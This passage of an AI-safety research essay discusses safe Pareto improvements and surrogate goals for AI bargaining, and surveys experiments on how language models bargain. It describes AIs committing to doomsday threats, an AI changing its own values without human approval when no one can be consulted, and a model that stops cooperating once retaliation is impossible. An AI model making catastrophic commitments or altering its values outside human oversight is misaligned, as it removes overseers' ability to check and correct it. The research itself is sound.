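In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni describes the same guarantee as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. The two descriptions match if the other side demands the efficient outcome it likes best. If Bob demands all 100 units, Alice gets 0 by conceding, which is also her lowest payoff on the frontier. If he demands 70 instead, she would get 30 by conceding, but the theorem still guarantees her only 0. So the theorem guarantees only that she does no worse than if she had conceded to the most extreme efficient demand Bob could have made.

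The table shows what this is worth in several versions of the 100-unit game, with Alice's payoff first.

| Version of the game | Payoffs from a clash | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A clash destroys the 100 units | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A clash also costs each side 100 | −100, −100 | 0, 0 |
| Bob's payoff can't exceed 50 | 0, 0 | 50, 0 |
| Every efficient agreement gives each side at least 30 | 0, 0 | 30, 30 |

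In the basic game, the guarantee adds nothing, because each side's worst efficient agreement is no better for it than a clash. Alice and Bob may still gain by renegotiating, but only if they happen to accept some of the same outcomes. When a clash leads to a destructive fight, the guarantee saves each of them 100.

Because Bob's payoff is capped, Alice gets at least 50 in every efficient agreement, while Bob may get as little as 0. When her Kalai–Smorodinsky claim of 66.7 is incompatible with his Nash claim of 50, her guaranteed minimum equals what she would have got by conceding, but his is 0, compared with the 33.3 he would have got by conceding. Yudkowsky's graduated concessions have the same guaranteed minimum.

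The guarantee therefore helps agents more when conflict would be catastrophic than when they would merely miss out on a deal. It also requires each agent to know the other's payoffs, since otherwise neither can work out where the frontier ends.

### Higher demands when conflict is cheaper

An SPI makes both sides better off for any given pair of demands, but the agents might choose different demands because they expect to use it. Insurance has a similar problem, called *moral hazard*, where people take more risks when someone else bears part of the loss.

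In the doomsday example, suppose Bob can demand either 50 or 80 percent. He thinks Alice will insist on half with probability *q* and will otherwise accept 20 percent. Without renegotiation, demanding 80 has an expected value of 80(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, which is better than a certain 50 only if *q* is below about 0.17. With renegotiation, a clash gives him 10 instead of −100, so demanding 80 is better if *q* is below about 0.43.

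If *q* is 0.3, Bob demands 50 when there is no renegotiation and 80 when he expects it. If Alice insists on half, she would get 50 without renegotiation but only 10 with it. Renegotiation therefore makes her worse off, even though it improves the outcome of every clash.

Alice will therefore want some assurance about Bob's demands before she takes part. DiGiovanni considers two possible conditions:

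- **Participation independence:** Bob demands what he would have demanded if Alice hadn't taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** Bob demands what he would have demanded if he had known in advance that Alice wouldn't take part.

Bob can meet the participation condition without meeting the foreknowledge condition. Suppose he expects Alice to renegotiate, so he submits a program that demands 80 whether or not hers renegotiates. He fails the foreknowledge condition because he would have demanded only 50 if he had known she wouldn't renegotiate.

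Participation independence gives Alice a good reason to renegotiate once Bob has settled on 80, because she gets 10 instead of −100. It holds automatically when agents commit simultaneously, as they do in the 2025 paper. But it doesn't protect her from the higher demand. It also doesn't protect anyone if Bob expects Alice to renegotiate and she can't or won't, because his demand of 80 then sets off the device.

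DiGiovanni thinks it is an open question whether agents also need foreknowledge independence. This condition seems more relevant for a developer deciding whether to make SPIs available at all, because it rules out the case in which everyone makes riskier demands because they expect an SPI to limit their losses. It is also harder to satisfy. Oesterheld worries that if someone plans to give their AI a surrogate goal in 20 years, the plan might change many of their decisions in the meantime.

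Adopting a surrogate goal before choosing its demands could help an AI limit the loss. The AI would then have something to lose when others threaten that goal, so it would have no reason to become reckless. If it chose its demands first, knowing that any threats would be aimed at something it didn't yet care about, it would have less reason for restraint.

### Beliefs and counterfactuals

The no-punishment assumption seems reasonable if programs respond to fine details of each other. Suppose Alice offers Bob a fallback only if he doesn't bargain harder with agents that use SPIs. He would lose the fallback by bargaining harder, so she shouldn't expect him to. But agents that fear exploitation might avoid looking closely at each other and rely on crude information, such as whether the other side uses SPIs. Bob might then decline to use SPIs and demand more from anyone who does.

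Lukas Finnveden pointed out a related flaw in the 2025 algorithm. The algorithm offers the fallback to any program of the right general type, even one that makes more aggressive proposals during renegotiation, so Bob has little to lose by being aggressive. The theorem still holds because it assumes that nobody reacts this way, but that assumption is harder to believe for the algorithm as written. DiGiovanni thinks making the offer conditional would fix the problem, though he has not yet confirmed this formally.

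Like Clippy, Alice has to verify what the other side would have demanded if she hadn't taken part. An agent that can read the other's code precisely may be able to do this, but real AI systems may not be so transparent. DiGiovanni wants to find out whether surrogate goals could avoid this problem. If Bob gives a successor a surrogate goal and leaves all the bargaining to it, Alice might only have to verify that he changed its goals.

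In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study SPIs that rely on commitments the parties can verify afterwards. In one version, the agents agree to play a *token game* and convert its result into an outcome of the real game. They might simulate a war and then divide the territory as if the war had really happened. As in Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper, the benefit must be certain without a forecast of how the delegates will play.

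The 2025 results also assume that the agents commit simultaneously, which may not hold, since one agent could announce its program early to influence the other. DiGiovanni reports that in unpublished work, the main argument doesn't seem to depend on this assumption, but he wants to check more carefully. If the order does matter, an AI that waits too long to commit to an SPI could lose the chance to use one.

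### Keeping the option open

DiGiovanni expects that AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will use SPIs by default. He doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, because earlier AIs or the people overseeing them might make commitments that rule SPIs out. For example, an AI that has committed to triggering a doomsday device whenever someone refuses its demand, without exception, can't later agree to leave the device off.

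Even a sensible safety rule could have this effect. In one of DiGiovanni's scenarios, developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone, and thinks this would add little risk of the AI ending up with the wrong values. That may be too optimistic, because the exception applies only when no human can check whether the new goal is harmless. Developers could reduce this risk by approving a specific surrogate goal in advance.

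The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs, and whether giving them information about SPIs helps. It also wants to learn when agents would individually choose to use SPIs, so that it can advise AI companies on low-effort ways to keep the option available, such as including good explanations of SPIs in training data.

The third part prepares for AI systems to take over some of the research. DiGiovanni and his colleagues are building a benchmark to find out which tasks they can safely delegate. One candidate is spotting places where a document confuses different meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs". In their experience, current models help with some tasks but are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background.

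## Testing how current AI systems bargain

An AI agent that asks for half of 100 units may be following a fairness rule, or it may have worked out that half has the highest expected value against the opponents it expects. To tell which, a tester has to change something that affects only one of these ways of reasoning and see whether the demand changes.

### A test that could separate the two methods

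The first half of such a test would keep the payoffs fixed and vary what the agent knows about its opponent. For example, the tester could tell the agent how 100 earlier opponents from the same population behaved in the 100-unit game.

| Earlier opponents' demands | Expected-value demand | Fair or focal demand |
|---|---|---|
| 90 demanded 30, 10 demanded 50 | 70 | 50 |
| 10 demanded 30, 90 demanded 50 | 50 | 50 |
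| 10 demanded 50, 90 demanded 70 | 30 | 50 |

An agent might also demand 70 in the top row and 50 in the bottom row. That would suggest it mixes the two approaches, taking advantage of opponents who give in but refusing to give in itself.

The second half would keep the agent's beliefs about the other side fixed and vary the description. Suppose the units are plots of land on a map, and in every version half of the earlier opponents demanded 40 plots and half demanded 60. Demanding 40 always succeeds, while demanding 60 succeeds half the time and averages 30, so an expected-value agent should demand 40 whatever the map looks like. An agent that relies on focal points should demand 50 on a plain map, and 60 if a river leaves 60 plots on its side. The tester has to tell the agent that the earlier opponents saw the same map, because otherwise the river would be evidence about what the other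 side will do, and an expected-value agent would have good reason to respond to it.

Making the game less symmetrical, for example by capping the opponent's payoff at 50, could show which fairness rule an agent uses. If earlier opponents behaved as in the top row of the table, an expected-value agent demands 70 with or without the cap. An agent that uses Nash's rule demands 50 in both cases, while one that uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule demands 50 without the cap and 66.7 with it.

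This test is only a proposal, and none of the experiments below ran both halves of it. The agent might not believe the figures, so the tester should also ask separate copies of it to forecast the opponent's demand. Asking the agent to explain its demand is less reliable, because the reason it gives may not be what produced the demand.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested whether showing a model how many groups would gain from each possible plan helps it reach agreement. Qwen3-Next-80B played three representatives, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. One of them chose from four plans, two of which benefited every group. Any of the three could veto the choice, and a veto left every group with a fallback payoff. In each of 60 games, two copies of the proposer saw the same payoffs, but only one also saw how many groups would gain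 from each plan. The copies that saw these counts reached a mutually beneficial agreement in 31 games, compared with 6 for the copies that didn't.

Proposers choosing at random would have put a mutually beneficial plan to the vote about 30 times. The representatives vetoed all 83 plans that would have lost their own group points, so proposers without the counts mostly chose plans that had no chance of passing. This is poor expected-value reasoning, but it isn't clear evidence of focal reasoning. The counts may have made the mutual gains stand out, or they may have given the model the result of arithmetic it had been skipping. A proper test would have to change the description without making the calculation easier.

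### Matching without communication

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions came in three versions: pick any answer, guess what another player would pick, or try to match another player. They ran each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders, and measured how likely two players were to choose the same answer.

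When the instruction was just to pick an answer, the models matched each other more often than people did. Their advantage shrank when the task was to guess or to match. They remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. Part of the models' agreement seems to come from shared habits, since they agreed even when they weren't asked to. Models from the same family agreed even more. Such habits help an agent match its own copies but may not help with an agent from another developer.

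More reasoning didn't help. At higher reasoning settings, the open-weight model GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. Two agents that saw the options in different orders would choose differently. This also illustrates why a tester shouldn't rely on a model's stated reasons.

Prompting the models to choose the option most salient to humans had little effect, but prompting them to choose the one most culturally relevant to humans brought them up to or above the human level on both sets of questions. If two developers prompt their agents differently, the agents might look for different focal points.

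### Instructions to be greedy or fair

Aharon's team also tested a game with a conflict of interest, the Bargaining Table. Two players sit at different positions on a board with several disks. For each disk, both players say which of them should have it. If they agree, the player they named gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, each loses 20 percent of it. Two sizes of GPT-oss played one side, and the researchers took the other side's choices from an earlier experiment with 93 students.

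| Model and instructions | Model's average payoff | Students' average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, no special instructions | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| Larger model, greedy | 27.3 | 31.5 |
| Larger model, cooperative | 29.1 | 32.9 |
| Smaller model, no special instructions | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| Smaller model, greedy | 25.3 | 15.0 |
| Smaller model, cooperative | 29.9 | 18.1 |

Telling the models to be greedy lowered both their own payoffs and the students', though only slightly for the larger model. Greed could have raised the models' payoffs in this game, because a player who clashes over a disk loses only a fifth of its value. Let *p* be the probability that the other player will give up a disk worth *v*. Claiming the disk yields *pv* − 0.2(1 − *p*)*v* on average. Giving it up yields −0.2*pv*, because both players lose if each assigns the disk to the other. An expected-value agent should therefore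 claim any disk that the other player has more than a 1 in 7 chance of giving up. The greedy instructions seem to have led the models to claim disks that the students were less likely than that to give up. Maximising expected payoff sometimes requires letting the other player have a disk, so it is different from acting greedily.

Results from other games are mixed. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi et al., 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models of that period, and found that acting aggressively or pretending to be desperate could substantially raise a model's win rate. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) used a trust game, in which one player sends money that grows on the way and the other decides how much to send back. Models generally exchanged less when told to play a selfish character, but they evidently interpreted the instruction differently.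 As selfish players in a repeated version, Claude returned 0 percent, Bard 9 percent and ChatGPT-4 19 percent, compared with 28 percent for people.

Singh (2026), in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, reports that Mouri Zadeh Khaki and Choi linked unfair behaviour by negotiating agents to prompts that told them to maximise their rewards aggressively. In the abstract of their 2026 paper, Mouri Zadeh Khaki and Choi instead emphasise that hidden gender and social biases in training data can skew outcomes, and add that giving buyer agents an extra persona can reduce these biases. Singh's summary is therefore weak support for the claim that self-interested prompts make agents unfair.

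### Demands and offers in well-known games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 percent of the total in the demand game and offered 40 to 50 percent in the ultimatum game. OpenAI's newest models demanded more and offered less.

Neither way of reasoning explains the low demands well. Two agents that each demand 41 of 100 units leave 18 unclaimed, and two that demand 32 leave 36. An agent that was sure of facing a demand of 41 would ask for 59 if it were maximising expected value, and for 50 if it wanted a fair share. But these figures are averages, so a few very low demands could hide many demands for exactly half. The nine frontier models also played only against fixed strategies, with a single trial for each combination of game and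 strategy. (The paper's totals don't quite add up, either. Its plan for the other 16 models alone comes to 54,560 trials, but it reports 51,906 for all 25.)

The ultimatum offers are consistent with both fairness and expected-value reasoning. Offers of 50 percent and 40 percent earned proposers the most against the students in Calvillo and Burgeno's experiment, so a fair proposer and a purely selfish one could easily make the same offer.

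A model's cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not predict its demands in bargaining. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, but when models played each other, their demands ranged only from 32 to 51 percent. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma will make modest demands in bargaining.

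Familiarity with the ultimatum game may explain some of the models' fair behaviour. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested how emotional prompts affect which offers models accept, and suggests that the results may be consistent because the game appears so often in training data. Singh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) found that fairness in models' bargaining comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

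A memorised equal split can still be useful. If both agents have learned that people usually divide 100 units equally, each has good reason to expect the other to demand 50. Memorisation helps much less when the parties differ and several well-known rules conflict, as in the example with the cap. Good results in the plain 100-unit game are therefore weak evidence of how well the same agents would handle the harder cases.

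### An expected-value agent in a trading game

Qian and colleagues used a less familiar game to compare people and language models with an agent that explicitly maximises its expected payoff. Three players start with 10 chips of each colour. Everyone values green chips at $0.50, but each player has private values for the other colours, drawn at random from $0.10 to $1.00. The players take turns proposing trades of one colour for another, for a total of nine proposals. If both other players accept a proposal, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade.

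For each possible trade, the expected-value agent multiplies its gain by the probability that someone will accept. Suppose it values blue chips at $0.90 each, wants to buy five with green chips, and knows only the range of the others' values.

| Green chips offered for 5 blue | Gain if someone accepts | Chance that someone accepts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3.00 | 40% | $1.19 |
| 4 | $2.50 | 56% | $1.39 |
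| 5 | $2.00 | 69% | $1.38 |
| 6 | $1.50 | 80% | $1.20 |

The agent's best offer is four chips for five, which fails 44 percent of the time. After each response, the agent rules out any private values inconsistent with what the others did, then recalculates.

Groups of these agents captured 74 to 80 percent of the maximum total gain, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, groups of GPT-4o agents captured 62 percent and groups of people 59 percent. A total of 216 people took part in the experiment. Gemini 1.5 Pro captured less, 42 to 45 percent across the versions. Having the language models generate several proposals and choose among them made little difference.

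People and GPT-4o reached similar totals but bargained very differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, which looks fair even though the chips may be worth different amounts to the two sides. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. Other copies of the same model usually accepted their offers. GPT-4o's early trades often used up chips that it needed for better trades later. The expected-value agents asked for more chips than they offered, and their proposals were often rejected.

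The conditions favoured the expected-value agent, however. It assumes that the others will accept any trade that benefits them at all, which was true in the experiment because all the players in a group were copies of the same agent. People may reject a profitable trade that seems unfair, so the agent might do worse with human partners. A rejected proposal also used up only one of nine turns, whereas a clash in the 100-unit game leaves both players with nothing. The percentages measure the whole group's gain, so they don't show whether an aggressive agent would get more than a fair-minded partner.

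After the game, the human players described their strategies. Maximising profit was the most common answer, and others mentioned collaboration or fairness. None of these descriptions predicted how well a player did. Qian's team recommends that developers look at how an agent bargains as well as what it earns. If people discover that an AI concedes easily, they may start to demand more.

### Comparing negotiated prices with theory

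In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra negotiate as buyer and seller. When neither knew what the item was worth to the other, they traded about 92 percent of the time. Related theoretical models give an upper bound of about 74 percent, though none matches this setting exactly. Prices differed from the midpoint between the seller's cost and the buyer's value by about 8.7 percent of the gap between them. If the cost is $1,000 and the value is $1,100, that is $8.70 away from the $1,050 midpoint.

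The researchers then told each side what the item was worth to the other and compared the prices with those predicted by the economist Ariel Rubinstein's model, in which the parties take turns making offers. Each party has a *discount factor*, the fraction of a deal's value that remains after one round of delay. If the seller moves first, with discount factor *s* for the seller and *b* for the buyer, the seller gets (1 − *b*)/(1 − *sb*) of the gap. When both factors are 0.9, the seller's share is 52.6 percent, which gives a price of $1,052.63 in the example.

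The theoretical price is so close to the midpoint that we can't tell from prices near either one whether the agents are reasoning strategically or splitting the difference. In theory, each side's share of the gap depends only on patience, so it should stay the same if the seller's cost changes. Deng and colleagues found that it stayed roughly constant, but an agent that always aimed for the same fraction of the gap, without considering delay, would produce the same result. The researchers hadn't told the agents their discount factors, and estimated them afterwards from the prices.

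Prompts about patience moved prices as the theory predicts, but the impatient agent was instructed to close quickly even at a slightly worse price, so it could have produced this result just by obeying. Telling the buyer the seller's cost is a better manipulation, because it changes what the buyer knows without changing its goals. This reduced the seller's first-mover advantage, except when the gap was large. But a buyer who wanted to pay the midpoint would also use this information, since finding the midpoint requires knowing both the seller's cost and the buyer's own value.

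### People who bargain with an AI

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) varied the participants' opponents. Participants divided 100 points in up to three offers, and the first player made the first and third. Each stage of delay multiplied the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

If everyone cared only about points, the second player would accept any last offer, so the first player could expect to get 100 in stage three. That 100 is worth 60 to the first player in stage two, so the second player would have to offer 60 and would keep 40. That 40 is worth 16 to the second player in stage one, so the first player should open by offering 16 and keeping 84.

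Some participants bargained with another person, some with an agent based on GPT, and some with a GPT agent whose earnings could affect another participant's payment. People offered more to other people than to the AI. Linking the AI's earnings to a person's payment didn't significantly raise offers to the AI, but made responders more willing to accept its unfair offers, and agreements came sooner.

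Lower offers to the AI could come from proposers who maximize expected value and think the AI will settle for less, or from people who care less about treating a machine fairly. Fu and colleagues asked participants about their beliefs before and after the game, and concluded that beliefs were probably not the main reason the treatments affected proposers and responders differently. They put more weight on the advantage of moving first, which was larger against the AI.

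An AI that chooses its offers by expected value needs to know how often people accept offers from AIs, which may differ from how often they accept offers from other people. Fu and colleagues found no significant difference between how people responded to unfair offers from a human and from an AI that bargained only for itself. But they cite work by Borthakur and colleagues (2025), in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable ones from a human. The AI may also need to know whether the people it bargains with know whom it represents.

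### From these games to high-stakes bargaining

Few of these experiments let agents bind themselves, although much of the concern about conflict between AIs is about incompatible commitments. Language models may instead be too willing to compromise. In early trials of Deng's experiment, agents tended to compromise on their minimum acceptable price, so the researchers wrote prompts that repeatedly described it as absolute. Singh likewise reports that Bhattacharya and colleagues found that models struggled with commitment in high-stakes settings. But an instruction in a prompt isn't a commitment that the other side can verify. A program could hold an agent to its demand even if the underlying model were inclined to compromise.

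A more relevant experiment would give language models the choices that Chlaß and Miettinen gave their students, and also let them decide when to commit and whether to look at the other side's commitment first. The tester could also vary the damage from a clash. An expected-value agent should become more cautious as the damage grows, but a model might treat an imaginary disaster differently from a real one.

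A model's behaviour in a long game may also not predict well how it will act in a single encounter. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time through round nine but never in round ten, when the other side could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten. A one-off, high-stakes negotiation is more like that final round than the earlier ones.

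Results may not carry over to the next version of a model, either. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent over four generations. Changing the language of the prompt also changed the average opening offer in a 2026 study by Sinha and colleagues, which Fu and colleagues cite.

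Researchers could also test how agents reason about copies of themselves. Suppose a tester tells the agent that its opponent has a 40 percent chance of being an exact copy, and that other opponents demand 30 with probability 0.95 and 50 with probability 0.05. An evidential decision theorist should demand 50, because demanding 70 has an expected value of only 39.9. A causal decision theorist may demand either, depending on what it expects its copy to do. A demand of 70 would therefore count against evidential reasoning, but a demand of 50 would be consistent with both theories.

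The Center on Long-Term Risk cites work by Cooper and colleagues for the view that attitudes to decision theory aren't self-correcting. If so, views that early AIs or their developers happen to hold could influence how later AIs bargain. The Center would like AI research assistants to eventually help investigate this. It thinks current models reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, but it bases this on informal experience and gives no success rates.

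The Center's planned evaluations will look for commitments that would rule out such improvements, and will also check whether a model considers the improvements at all when they are relevant. The Center expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how well results from current models will apply to later ones. It hopes to share the data with safety teams at AI companies. It is focusing on narrow mistakes because trying to change how models bargain in general could backfire, for example by making them delay commitments that would have helped both sides.
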